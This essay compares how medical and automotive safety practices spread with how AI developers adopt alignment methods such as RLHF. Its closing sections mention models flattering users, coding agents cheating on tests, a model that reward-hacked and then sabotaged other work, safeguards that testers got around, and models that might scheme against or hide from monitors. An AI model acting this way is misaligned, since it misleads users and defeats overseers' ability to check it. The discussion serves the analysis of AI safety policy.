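60% × ($17 million − $8 million) = $5.4 million

So the hospital should put up the cards now and wait on the ventilation, although the evidence for the ventilation is better. Each further year of waiting costs $600,000, so the hospital should build the ventilation at once if the study would take more than seven years or if nobody is running one.

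The European advice on beta blockers stayed in place for years after evidence emerged against it, even though a pill seems as easy to withdraw as a reminder card. Herrera-Perez and colleagues warn that doctors resist giving up established practices and do so slowly. Adopting a practice can also prevent the study that would have corrected it, as happened with surgical checklists in countries that made them national policy. Decision-makers should therefore consider both whether people could drop a practice and how quickly they would.

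Shojania and colleagues proposed a compromise, promoting the drugs and analysing outcomes later, but the later study may give the wrong answer unless it is randomised. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* found fewer deaths after hip fracture surgery among patients taking beta blockers, but those patients may have differed in other ways. A safer compromise is to introduce the practice first in randomly chosen places.

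### Telling reasonable doubt from obstruction

Waiting is worthwhile only if a study could change the decision, someone does the study, and people act on the result. This suggests that reasonable critics who ask for more time can name the evidence that would change their minds, help to gather it or at least don't obstruct the work, and change their position when they see that evidence.

Waiting for more evidence also makes sense only if that evidence can be obtained. A trial large enough to show that anesthesia monitors prevent rare disasters would need millions of patients, so a critic who insisted on one would in effect be rejecting the monitors permanently.

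Klein had a fair point about chance in 1847, but his protest helped to stop the commission that could have tested that point, and the good results of 1848 did not change his mind. The Ontario researchers did far better, since they gathered evidence from 101 hospitals and still wanted surgeons to use the checklist for its other benefits. The carmakers were right about the danger to children, and GM put airbags on the road, but the industry fought the rule for years and acted under pressure from the law and its customers.

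These tests also apply to people who promote a practice. In the dispute over beta blockers, the doubters passed. Kleinman said what evidence was missing, and Devereaux and colleagues, who had published doubts about the basis for the recommendations, spent nearly five years recruiting patients to supply it. AHRQ's reviewers had also called for more research, but the agency didn't withdraw its general endorsement until 2013. The European Society of Cardiology issued its strongest recommendation after the POISE results were published, and took five years to withdraw it. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that stubborn supporters of an entrenched practice may misread or distort the evidence against it.

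## What overcame resistance across these cases?

No single cause changed people's behavior in every case. Practices tended to spread fastest when the people who had to change got something out of it, such as an easier operation, a lower insurance premium or a car that sold better. When the benefit went mostly to someone else, governments and managers could often get a practice adopted but had much less success getting people to follow it every time.

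The table separates the maternity doctors of the 1840s, who first had to be persuaded, from modern hospital staff, who already believe that clean hands matter.

| Practice | Evidence at the time | Who paid | Who gained | Could users see the benefit? | What changed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand disinfection in maternity wards | Doubtful in 1847, strong by 1850 | Doctors, in effort and reputation | Mothers | Only in death rates over many months | Germ theory and Lister's antisepsis | About 35 |
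| Hand hygiene in modern hospitals | Good for clean hands, weak for campaigns | Staff, in time and sore skin | Mainly patients | Almost never | Hand rub at the bedside, some feedback | Over a century, and staff still skip it about half the time |
| Surgical checklist | One before-and-after study | Surgeons, in time and authority | Patients | Occasionally, after a near miss | Campaigns and mandates, with training in some places | Under one to the first national programmes, but use is still patchy |
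| Anesthesia monitoring | Accident records, no trial | Hospitals, for the machines | Patients and anesthesiologists | Yes, within seconds or minutes | Costly lawsuits, a good device and the profession's own rules | About seven |
| Airbags | Mostly crash tests with dummies | Carmakers, then buyers | Occupants and insurers | Only in a crash | A firm deadline, then buyers, then a law | Almost 30 |

The periods in the last column are only roughly comparable because they start at different kinds of event. The 35 years for maternity wards start from Semmelweis's discovery, the seven years for monitoring from the sale of a practical oximeter, and the 30 years for airbags from the first proposed rule. The checklist's spread looks quick because health ministries and hospital managers could adopt it on surgeons' behalf.

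### Rogers's five attributes

Everett Rogers, who popularized the S-shaped curve of adoption, thought the speed at which a new practice spreads depends on how it looks to the people who might use it. He listed five attributes, which *The views of health guideline developers on the use of automation* defines. Relative advantage is how much better the practice is, or seems, than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, habits and needs. Complexity slows adoption. Trialability means people can try the practice before committing to it, and observability means they can see its results.

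The results of safety practices tend to be hard to observe. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) points out that prevention usually requires people to act now to avoid something unwanted later, and that it spreads slowly partly because the reward is delayed.

The pulse oximeter does well on all five attributes, and it spread quickly. But the list has weaknesses as an explanation of these cases. It doesn't specify who gets the relative advantage, which matters when a nurse does the work and a patient avoids the infection. It also doesn't explain why buyers ignored airbags in 1976 but wanted them in 1992, when airbags were no easier to try out and their results were hardly more visible to the average driver. And anyone who already knows that a practice spread slowly can usually find something it was incompatible with.

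### Ether and antisepsis

Surgeons seem to have adopted ether anesthesia much faster than antisepsis, which arrived about twenty years later. William Morton, a Boston dentist, demonstrated ether on a surgical patient on 16 October 1846. According to *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013), surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world by the following June. Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method in 1867. Two decades later, a trainee at the hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether found that surgeons barely washed their hands and still operated in coats stiff with old blood.

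Gawande rejects several explanations for why anesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. Painless surgery attracted paying patients, but a lower death rate should have attracted them too. Both innovations went against what surgeons believed. Both were also hard to use. The ether inhaler needed constant adjustment, and many surgeons switched to chloroform, which could kill if the dose was imprecise.

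Atul Gawande's "Slow Ideas" gives two reasons why surgeons adopted ether faster than antisepsis. First, ether addressed pain, which was visible and immediate, while antisepsis addressed germs, which were invisible and did their harm well after the operation. Second, ether helped the surgeon as well as the patient. Before ether, surgeons had to race through an operation while attendants held down a screaming patient. Antisepsis made their work more unpleasant, because they had to operate in a spray of carbolic acid that burned their hands.

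The contrast in speed is less extreme than these dates suggest. The months Gawande gives for ether are the time until some surgeon in each place first tried it. He says ether took seven years to reach virtually every hospital in America and Britain, which is a fairer comparison with the generation that antisepsis took to become routine. Antisepsis also had more parts, and surgeons could adopt some without the others. The Boston surgeons who hardly washed were already soaking their instruments in carbolic acid.

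Lynøe and colleagues disagree about how fast Lister's method spread. They write that surgeons accepted it "rather promptly", but don't say when. One midwives' school was using carbolic acid by 1879, 12 years after Lister's papers, and the New York Maternity Hospital adopted antiseptics in 1883, 16 years after them. That is faster than the uptake of Semmelweis's handwashing but slower than that of ether.

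The more important disagreement is whether surgeons benefited from antisepsis. Lynøe and colleagues think they did. They argue that anesthesia had led to more operations and more deaths, which damaged surgeons' reputation, and that Lister's method helped restore it. They also argue that his use of a spray implied the danger came from the air, which fitted older ideas about disease and drew attention away from surgeons' hands. This second argument is weaker, because Lister also used carbolic acid to clean hands. But if antisepsis did improve surgeons' reputation, Gawande overstates the contrast between anesthesia, which helped surgeons, and antisepsis, which he says only burdened them.

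In their account, ether spread quickly because it relieved pain and made surgery easier, and the number of deaths after surgery seems to have risen as a result. So rapid adoption shows that a practice appeals to its users, but not that it makes patients safer.

Ether had both advantages, so one pair of innovations cannot show which of Gawande's two differences mattered more. Modern hand hygiene helps to separate them. Hospital staff are much more likely to clean their hands after contact with body fluids than before touching a patient, although the germs are invisible both times. This suggests that a benefit to the person doing the work matters a lot, even when nobody can see it. But disgust at body fluids may explain part of the gap.

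A visible benefit to the user isn't always enough to make a practice spread. Oral rehydration solution, a mixture of sugar, salt and water, keeps people with cholera from dying of dehydration. By Gawande's account, 3.6% of the cholera patients who were given it in a refugee camp in 1971 died, compared with the usual 30%. Cholera's symptoms are obvious, and parents badly want their children to live, yet a decade later use of the solution had hardly spread. Making a vomiting child drink more seemed futile, the ingredients had to be mixed in the right proportions, and parents had no reason to trust this mixture more than anything else they had tried.

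### Do doctors follow their colleagues?

*Medical Innovation*, a 1966 book by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, is the best-known evidence that people adopt a practice because their colleagues have. The book describes how doctors in four Illinois cities began prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953.

*Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) describes how Coleman, Katz and Menzel searched pharmacy records for three days in each month to find when each doctor first prescribed tetracycline, rather than relying on doctors' memories. To map the connections between doctors, they interviewed 228 of them about whom they turned to for advice and with whom they discussed cases. Of the 125 doctors whose prescriptions they could date, 109 had used tetracycline within about 16 months. Doctors who advised one another or discussed cases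 tended to start at about the same time. Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that informal conversations between colleagues had spread the drug, especially soon after its release and among doctors who had many such conversations.

Burt reanalysed the data and found that doctors' own preferences mattered more than contagion, the influence of earlier users on later ones. If contagion had dominated, adoption should have started slowly, because there were few users to learn from, but it did not. When doctors did seem to follow others, they followed those with a similar position among their colleagues, whom they might have seen as rivals, rather than the people they talked to.

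A later reanalysis, *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001), points out that the original study left out advertising. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or about two a week. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three medical magazines and added them to the data. Without advertising in the analysis, doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who used the drug had two to three times the odds of starting it as doctors with no such exposure. With advertising included, none of the four measures of colleagues' influence was statistically significant, which suggests that doctors may have been reacting to the advertising and not to each other.

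This shows that the original evidence for contagion was weak, but it doesn't show that colleagues had no influence. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor each month and rose along with the number of users, so its apparent effect could be due to anything else that grew over time. One of the four estimates still implied that colleagues raised the odds by about 70%, although it was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

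The doctors' own reports suggest that salesmen and colleagues mattered at different stages. Van den Bulte and Lilien reproduce figures for 87 doctors who adopted the drug.

| Source of information | First source | Last source before adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company salesmen | 52% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 14% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 28% |
| Journal articles | 6% | 21% |
| Drug company periodicals | 3% | 21% |

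Doctors usually first heard about tetracycline from salesmen, but their last source before they started prescribing it was most often a colleague. They may have preferred to credit a colleague over a salesman, so these answers need some caution too. Personal contact probably helped tetracycline spread, but much of that contact was with salesmen who were paid to visit.

Doctors also needed little advice about tetracycline. It resembled antibiotics they already used, cost the same, had fewer side effects, and soon showed whether it was working. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a riskier decision. Their drug treated a chronic viral infection that could be fatal, its results were slow to appear, and experts were unsure how it compared with two older drugs. They controlled for sales calls on individual doctors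 and for changes that affected all doctors at once. They still found that colleagues influenced adoption, especially colleagues who prescribed a lot of the drug. Agha and Molitor similarly found that prominent physicians have much broader influence than less prominent ones.

Most safety practices are more like the riskier drug because users cannot easily tell whether they work, so we should expect respected colleagues to matter. In several cases they did. Gawande credits the eventual success of sterile surgery to young doctors who had trained in Germany and taught the methods at home. Hand hygiene campaigns suffered when senior doctors set a poor example. But Semmelweis had the support of some of Vienna's leading doctors and still lost his post. GM was a leading carmaker when it offered airbags in the 1970s, but its rivals did not follow.

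The largest success for personal persuasion is in Bangladesh, where the nonprofit BRAC began teaching oral rehydration in 1980. Its workers went door to door and had mothers mix the solution themselves. BRAC limited workers to ten households a day after finding that quality fell when they taught more, and paid them according to how much the mothers remembered when a monitor checked later. The programme reached 12 million families, and three decades later almost 90% of children with severe diarrhoea were getting the solution. Gawande also reports that child deaths from diarrhoea fell by more than 80% between 1980 and 2005, though other improvements in Bangladesh must have contributed. The BRAC workers were trained visitors with a financial incentive, so they resembled Lederle's salesmen at least as much as they resembled the mothers' neighbours.

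### Evidence and explanation

Better evidence did little on its own to overcome resistance. Doctors in Paris had the good figures from Vienna by 1850 and rejected them. Lynøe and colleagues give an older example from the Royal Navy, where the physician James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy in 12 sailors. The two who got citrus fruit recovered within a week, but the navy took more than 40 years to start supplying citrus. Some doubt was fair after such a small trial, but the navy could have run a larger one cheaply and quickly.

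Weak evidence often didn't prevent adoption either. Anesthesiologists accepted monitoring without a trial, and kept their oximeters after a trial of more than 20,000 patients found no overall benefit. Several countries had national checklist programmes before the main study of the checklist's effect on patients appeared. The maternity hospitals of the 1880s relied on weaker comparisons than the one from Vienna.

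Those maternity hospitals had germ theory, an explanation that most doctors accepted and that Semmelweis had lacked. But people have often adopted practices without an accepted explanation. Surgeons used ether without knowing how it worked, and the Vienna clinic seems to have kept up its precautions under a man who rejected the theory behind them. Understanding also doesn't guarantee action. Modern nurses and doctors know why they should clean their hands but sometimes don't, and the carmakers who resisted airbags understood the physics. An accepted explanation probably matters most while people are still deciding whether to believe in a benefit they cannot see. After that, the obstacles are mostly time, money and habit.

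### Design and feedback

Making a practice easier helps when effort is the obstacle. After Geneva's hospital put hand rub at bedsides, compliance rose among nurses but not among doctors, so something else was stopping the doctors. Ether was a nuisance to administer, but surgeons put up with that because ether helped them so much. Eventually a new specialty took over administering it.

A device can also force people to comply, but they may not tolerate it, as the failure of the seat-belt interlock showed. Once a factory had fitted an airbag, drivers didn't have to do anything to use it, so adoption and compliance were almost the same thing. Checklists and hand rub, by contrast, depend on somebody's effort every time.

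Fast feedback from the practice itself, like the oximeter's changing tone, is rare. Managers can supply feedback by tracking staff or discussing their results in meetings, but in the hand hygiene studies, compliance fell when the tracking or meetings stopped. Feedback seems to matter less for one-time purchases, since most drivers who chose a car with airbags never saw one inflate.

### Liability, buyers and law

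Fear of lawsuits encouraged anesthesiologists to adopt monitoring, but for years it discouraged carmakers from fitting airbags. The difference was what courts and the public treated as normal. Anesthesiologists took a legal risk by departing from their profession's written standards, while carmakers in the 1970s took one by fitting an unfamiliar device. Once airbags were common, leaving them out became a legal risk. Liability tends to reinforce practices that are already becoming normal, so it is a poor way to start a change. It also works only when someone can trace an injury to its cause. A misplaced breathing tube is easy to identify as the cause, but a patient with an infection can seldom show whose hands transmitted it.

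Buyers' demand best explains why Japanese carmakers switched from automatic belts to airbags when the law allowed either. But demand has an effect only if the seller loses something by ignoring it. Women in Vienna tried to avoid the deadlier clinic, but both clinics were free and belonged to the same hospital, so the hospital lost no income because of the women's preference. Anesthesia monitoring spread even though patients had little say over it.

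The firm legal deadline in the 1984 airbag rule got carmakers to replace ordinary belts almost exactly on schedule. Earlier deadlines achieved little because companies expected to defeat them. In Ontario, nearly all hospitals adopted the checklist after public reporting began, but deaths fell only slightly, if at all. A law was not always necessary, since European cars got airbags without one. Most American operating rooms probably already had oximeters when the anesthesiologists adopted their own rule on oximetry.

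### What so few cases can show

These comparisons can rule out simple claims, such as that good evidence is always enough or that nothing changes without a law. But the table's five rows are too few to show how much each cause contributed, since eight possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways.

The causes also arrived together. Around 1990, American carmakers faced a legal deadline, falling costs, new lawsuits, advertising by rivals and customers who hated automatic belts. If any one of these had been missing, airbags might have spread a few years later, or not at all until the 1991 law, and we can't tell which from the sales figures. The last step is often a formality, as when a profession makes a rule of what most of its members already do, so coming last doesn't show that a step caused the change.

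A more serious problem is that these cases are famous. A practice that spread as soon as a trial supported it makes a dull story and gets left out, so evidence will always seem to matter little in a collection of stories about resistance. The collection also omits good practices that never spread and were forgotten. All the practices in the table won at least official acceptance, so we can learn very little from them about what makes a good practice fail permanently.

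A fairer test would start with every safety practice that a good trial supported in, say, the 1990s, and follow each for twenty years. People who did not know how each practice had fared would rate its cost, its visibility and who benefited. The tetracycline study avoided some of these problems by comparing many doctors who faced the same choice at the same time. Even so, more than thirty years passed before anyone added advertising to the data.

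## Does this history carry over to AI developers?

This history partly carries over to AI developers. Like the carmakers of the 1970s, they are few, compete hard and make a product that can injure people who had no say in its design. But they may have to decide on an alignment method before anyone has built the systems that most need it, so they may not be able to measure whether it works, as hospitals could by counting deaths.

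Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, told Filan (2021) that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a well-known alignment method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

A hospital that improves its hand hygiene protects its own patients regardless of what other hospitals do. With AI, one developer's care may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers has a separate 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6%, and if one developer eliminates its own risk, it falls only to 7.8%. Gleave (2025) goes further in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, arguing that for many risks "we're only as safe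 as the least safe model". This argument fits deliberate misuse best, because criminals can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Where the danger comes from the most capable systems, the leading companies' decisions matter more.

### A safer feed for infants

Part of the case for pessimism comes from medicine. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asks how a rich society can fail to use an improvement that some of its members know about. His main example is feeding newborns who can't digest food.

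Doctors feed these babies through a vein. For decades the fat in the American feed came from soybean oil, and many babies who stayed on it developed liver disease. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) cites a study of 6,543 infants in which 14% of those fed this way for two to four weeks had the disease, as did 85% of those still on the feed after 100 days. Europe had a fish-oil alternative called Omegaven. In a comparison Yudkowsky cites of babies who already had liver damage, 4 of the 42 who got fish oil died or needed a new liver (10%), compared with 18 of the 49 who got soybean oil (37%).

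According to Scott Alexander's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, Boston Children's Hospital wanted Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy in 2002, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the import within 48 hours. Leftover supplies then protected laboratory mice from liver disease. The Boston team wrote almost 20 grant proposals and kept hearing that everyone knew the fat was not the cause of the disease. In 2004 they gave fish oil to a baby who was dying of it, and he recovered. But the manufacturer had little reason to seek approval, since the disease was rare, the product was cheap and the process was expensive, and it did not apply until 2012. The FDA approved Omegaven on 27 June 2018, according to Harvard Medical School's *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions*. Eight of the 14 years between the baby's recovery and the approval passed before anyone applied.

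The regulator did more to help than the usual account suggests. It granted exceptions for individual patients and paid for a small study. Alexander still blames the cost of approval for scaring off the manufacturer. Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital had been giving the feed to babies with liver disease since 2007, under rules for unapproved drugs, so Yudkowsky is wrong that only the Boston hospital could provide it in 2012.

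The evidence was also weaker than the gap between 10% and 37% makes it look. The 49 babies on soybean oil were earlier patients, not a randomised group. According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, they got up to three grams of soybean oil per kilogram of body weight a day, while babies in the two studies behind the approval got at most one gram of fish oil. That difference could matter a great deal. Guthrie and Burrin describe an early study in which 10 of 18 patients on three grams of soybean oil developed liver disease, compared with one of 17 on one gram. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion* (Chang, Puder and Gura, 2012) reported a noticeable fall in illness and deaths, but *New lipid emulsions* found no proven difference in deaths.

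Trials with equal doses gave more modest results. In one reviewed by Guthrie and Burrin, fish oil stopped the disease from getting worse but did not reverse it while the babies stayed on the feed. They did improve faster once they could eat. Another trial tested whether the disease could be prevented, but neither group developed it, so the trial could not show a difference. In a randomised trial of a blend of four oils, including fish oil, bilirubin (a marker of the liver disease) fell from 35 to 22 units over eight weeks, while it rose from 36 to 69 on soybean oil.

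In 2018, the FDA approved Omegaven as a source of calories and fatty acids for children who already had the disease, mainly because they grew normally on it. AAP News' *FDA OKs first injectable fish oil triglyceride emulsion for parenteral nutrition* (2018) explains that the studies could not show whether it was better than soybean oil. Nobody had shown that it prevented the disease, or that Yudkowsky's explanation, the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 fats, was correct.

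Fish oil probably helps babies who are already ill, but doctors were slow to get good evidence for it, and the early successes made that harder. The Boston doctors thought it would be unethical to withhold fish oil from a control group, and parents in a Hong Kong trial demanded it for their own babies. *Favorable fish oil outcomes in high risk preterm infants* (2017) quotes researchers who were still complaining, 13 years after the first recovery, that uncontrolled data kept accumulating. The case is therefore less an example of people ignoring proof than of Yudkowsky's deeper point that nobody who could have paid for a decisive trial in 2005 stood to gain from one.

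### From hospitals to AI

Yudkowsky sorts such failures into three kinds. In the first, the people who decide are not the people who benefit. In the second, those who know about a problem can't prove it to those who could fix it. In the third, everyone would benefit from switching to a new arrangement together, but anyone who switches alone loses out.

All three could apply to AI. If a country with a drug regulator, medical journals and sympathetic doctors takes 14 years to approve a feed for sick babies, it seems optimistic to expect companies in a race to do better with something more abstract. Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made a similar argument in a written debate with Christiano in December 2022. The two disagreed about most of it. Alfour expected a race to the bottom, thought alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and saw little time to improve. He thought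 more money would not help much because funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad, or from spending that protects a company's image. Governments may not make up for this. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that they show no signs of getting ready.

Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about AI for another reason. In a discussion with Richard Ngo, he calls alignment "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo is more hopeful, partly because he expects AI systems to eventually do most of the work. The difficulty of alignment is a separate worry from slow adoption, since companies can't neglect a method that nobody has found.

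Like any collection of stories about resistance, the argument from institutional failure leaves out the good ideas that were adopted quickly. The institutions that were slow to adopt fish oil were quick to adopt ether and oximeters, so we can't predict from their failures how they will treat the next good idea. In the chapter *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky himself warns that some readers will see one of his causes of failure in every problem and conclude each time that they can do better than the experts.

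### The alignment tax

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, uses the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by insisting on an aligned system, which could be money, time or capability. At one extreme, as markovial and Dakara explain, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. At the other, alignment destroys everything useful about the system, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with two responses, getting developers to accept the tax, by persuasion or agreement, or doing research that lowers it.

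Gleave, who works at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that without international regulation, researchers should aim for alignment methods "so good that everyone would want to use them" because they improve the product. His example is RLHF. No law requires it, but a developer that didn't use it would be at a disadvantage.

This is how oximeters spread, and how airbags spread after 1990, so it is a sensible aim. But it is a standard for researchers to meet, and Gleave doesn't claim that every necessary method can meet it. Ether also spread quickly, but it seems not to have made surgery safer. RLHF has a similar problem, because it rewards answers that people like, and people like to hear that they are right. A method like this can sell well and still leave out the part of alignment that customers don't notice. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of one of its models because it flattered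 users so much.

### How developers compare with earlier adopters

The table lists the main differences, with the earlier case that seems closest to each.

| Feature of AI development | Closest earlier case | Effect on uptake | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies decide | Carmakers | Speeds it | Fairly, but their number is growing |
| One change reaches every copy | Airbags fitted at the factory | Speeds it | Very, for changes to training |
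| Rivals copy quickly | Ether | Speeds it if the method improves the product | Fairly |
| Rivalry is intense | Airbags before and after 1990 | Slows costly methods, speeds popular ones | Fairly |
| Much of the harm falls on outsiders | Hand hygiene | Slows it | Very |
| No licensed profession | Anesthesia, as a contrast | Probably slows it | Not very |
| Failures may be rare, hidden or irreversible | Anesthesia accidents, in part | Slows it | Fairly |
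| Tests on today's models may not predict later results | None | Slows costly methods | Very unsure how much |

Persuading a handful of AI companies should be easier than persuading thousands of clinicians. In late 2025 Gleave counted three leading developers of closed models, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but more were catching up, including several that let anyone download their models. With so few companies, an agreement like carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking is possible if they want one. But having few companies doesn't ensure quick adoption, since a few carmakers held off the airbag for two decades.

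Software has a firmer advantage, because a developer that changes how it trains a model changes every copy, whereas a nurse may have to decide to clean her hands 100 times in a shift. Adopting a training method therefore brings compliance with it, as installing airbags did. Methods that need continuing effort lack this advantage. Having staff read a monitoring system's alerts, for example, could turn into box-ticking, as some checklists did. Downloadable models lack it too, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A developer can also install a safeguard everywhere but do it badly. Gleave's team got around the protections on two leading models within a week or two of testing. He thinks the basic approach works but that developers have been a little sloppy in applying it.

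Developers copy one another quickly. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024, and Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had their own. By contrast, the anesthesiologists took about seven years to go from a practical oximeter to a rule requiring one. But reasoning made models better at work that customers pay for, so its spread is weak evidence of how fast a method that only prevents harm would spread. Developers have also become more secretive, which makes it harder for rivals to copy their methods.

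AI developers may need to adopt safety practices quickly. Christiano told Filan that he expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, and that Yudkowsky might expect a month. If either is right, the anesthesiologists' seven years would be too long.

Competition can speed or slow the spread of a safety method. If a method delays a release by six months, a developer that uses it alone loses customers to those that don't, and may not make the world much safer. Christiano describes the same trap for society as a whole, because people who are uneasy about delegating work to AI may have no equally efficient alternative. Even so, he guessed in 2022 that alignment would get 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how bad the risks looked. He also guessed that concern would lead to three to six months of delay if the risks were significant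 but subtle, and one or two years in his typical bad scenario. Alfour guessed that alignment would get 1% to 5% of investment, and neither of them had much data.

Customers could push competing developers toward safer models. Gleave thinks many would accept a slightly weaker model that didn't lie about having finished a task, but they have no good way to compare models' honesty. Car buyers had a similar problem in 1976, when dealers rarely mentioned the airbag.

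Harm to outsiders is a more stubborn obstacle. Take an invented method that costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. Its value to the world is:

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, the method is worth $50 million to the company, or half its cost. A self-interested company would turn it down, even though its total benefit is ten times its cost. An extra $60 million in sales would reverse the decision, and courts or insurers might also reverse it by making the company bear more of the loss. Harms that customers feel are easier to deal with. Developers have worked hard to stop coding agents from cheating on tests because cheating makes the agents less useful, although Gleave's engineers still run into the problem.

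AI engineers also have no licensing body, and nothing quite like the society that made careful anesthesia a written standard in 1986. That probably slows the spread of safety practices. But professions have a mixed record. Europe's cardiologists kept recommending beta blockers for years after the evidence had turned against them, so it's hard to be confident that a profession of AI engineers would back the right methods.

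The nature of the failures may matter more. The Danish oximeter trial was too small to detect rare disasters, and a developer could likewise run a risky system for years without an accident. The kind of failure Christiano expects by default would also be hard to see. He compares humanity to a rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing happens. By the time people notice, AI systems may control the means of giving the work to anyone else. After airbags killed children, regulators could change the crash test, but some AI failures might leave no chance to change anything. Such failures are a reason to adopt safety methods before there is proof, but they also come without the visible accidents that have often pushed people to act.

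### Would success on today's models persuade a rival?

The women who came to the Vienna clinic in 1849 were much like those who came in 1848 and faced the same disease, so a good result one year was a good guide to the next. But an alignment method may have to work on systems far more capable than any researchers have tested it on, and those systems could differ in ways that make the method fail. For instance, a method that depends on people checking a model's work may succeed until the work becomes too complicated to check.

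More testing of the same kind doesn't remove this doubt. Suppose a developer gives a method a 50% chance of working at every level of capability, a 30% chance of working now but failing on much stronger models, and a 20% chance of not working at all. The method then passes a reliable test on today's models. That rules out the last possibility and leaves:

works at every level: 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%

works now, fails later: 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

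Passing the test another thousand times on the same models would not change these numbers, because a pass is expected under both remaining possibilities. Success on each new generation of models would help, but success on the next one would still be uncertain.

Christiano thinks researchers can do better by testing the assumption a method relies on. If the method requires understanding a model's internal workings, they can check whether they understand those of weaker models. If it requires that a model can't tell a test from real use, they can check that too. They should then prefer methods that have no particular reason to fail just as the systems become dangerous. He thought it almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, before it became catastrophic. For deceptive alignment, in which a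 model behaves well only until it can safely pursue other aims, he put the chance of studying it in time above 50%, if the problem arises at all.

Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over. A model outside the laboratory might, for example, store notes on the internet, where tools that inspect its internal workings would miss them. Christiano asked why such a change should come at about the same time as catastrophe, and Alfour answered that he expected the change to cause the catastrophe. Alfour also argued that people are bad at agreeing about abstract concepts, which makes it hard to settle whether a method has worked. Hospitals had a clearer measure, because people seldom disputed which patients had died even when they disagreed about the causes.

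Some later evidence favours Christiano. Gleave describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat in coding environments used for real products, then began sabotaging other work so that it or other agents could cheat more easily. Researchers can evidently study some of these failures while they are still fairly harmless. Barak adds that more capable models have scored better on several measures of alignment, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. He also thinks models have arguably passed the point where people alone can supervise them reliably, but alignment has kept improving instead of breaking down as people feared, because developers can use models to monitor other models.

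But Barak's good news depends on models not scheming, that is, not hiding their aims or working together against their monitors. If they started to, he says, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they are already quite aware of their situation. Hospitals have had a mild version of this problem, since staff clean their hands more when an auditor is near. Hospitals could check the auditors' figures against dispenser counts, but it isn't clear what could provide a similar check on a model that could recognise every test.

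A developer that hesitates over a rival's method may therefore be more like the sceptics of December 1847, who had a fair point, than those of 1850. But if it insists on proof from systems that don't exist yet, instead of naming a test that researchers could run now, it is in effect refusing. A company that only dislikes the cost can raise the same doubt, and outsiders will find it hard to tell it from one with a real concern about the evidence.

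How much this matters depends on the alignment tax. A developer can usually drop a method from its next model, as a hospital can take down reminder cards, so weak evidence is enough for a method with a low tax that is unlikely to do harm. The harder disputes will be over methods that cause months of delay. Christiano expected frightening demonstrations, such as an exercise in which an AI takeover seemed to have a real chance of success, to sway the leading companies. Near misses did win over some surgeons. Alfour thought companies would dismiss bad behaviour in the laboratory, and that there might be no near misses outside it, because a capable system would not try anything until it expected to succeed.

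## Which safety practices have AI developers adopted, and why?

The leading AI developers adopted training on human preferences within about two years of seeing it work on language models, and it made their products much better. They have also published safety frameworks and begun letting outside assessors work in their offices. These practices do little for customers and have spread less widely, and companies have weakened some of their promises.

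### Training on human preferences

After its first training, on huge amounts of text, a language model continues whatever it is given, so it may answer a question with more questions. RLHF makes it more helpful. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will prefer:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

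If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that score highly. The developer also penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce answers that score highly only because of the reward model's mistakes.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, when they used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method spread after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022. Testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's Claude followed in March 2023 and Meta's Llama 2 in July, both trained partly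 on human preferences.

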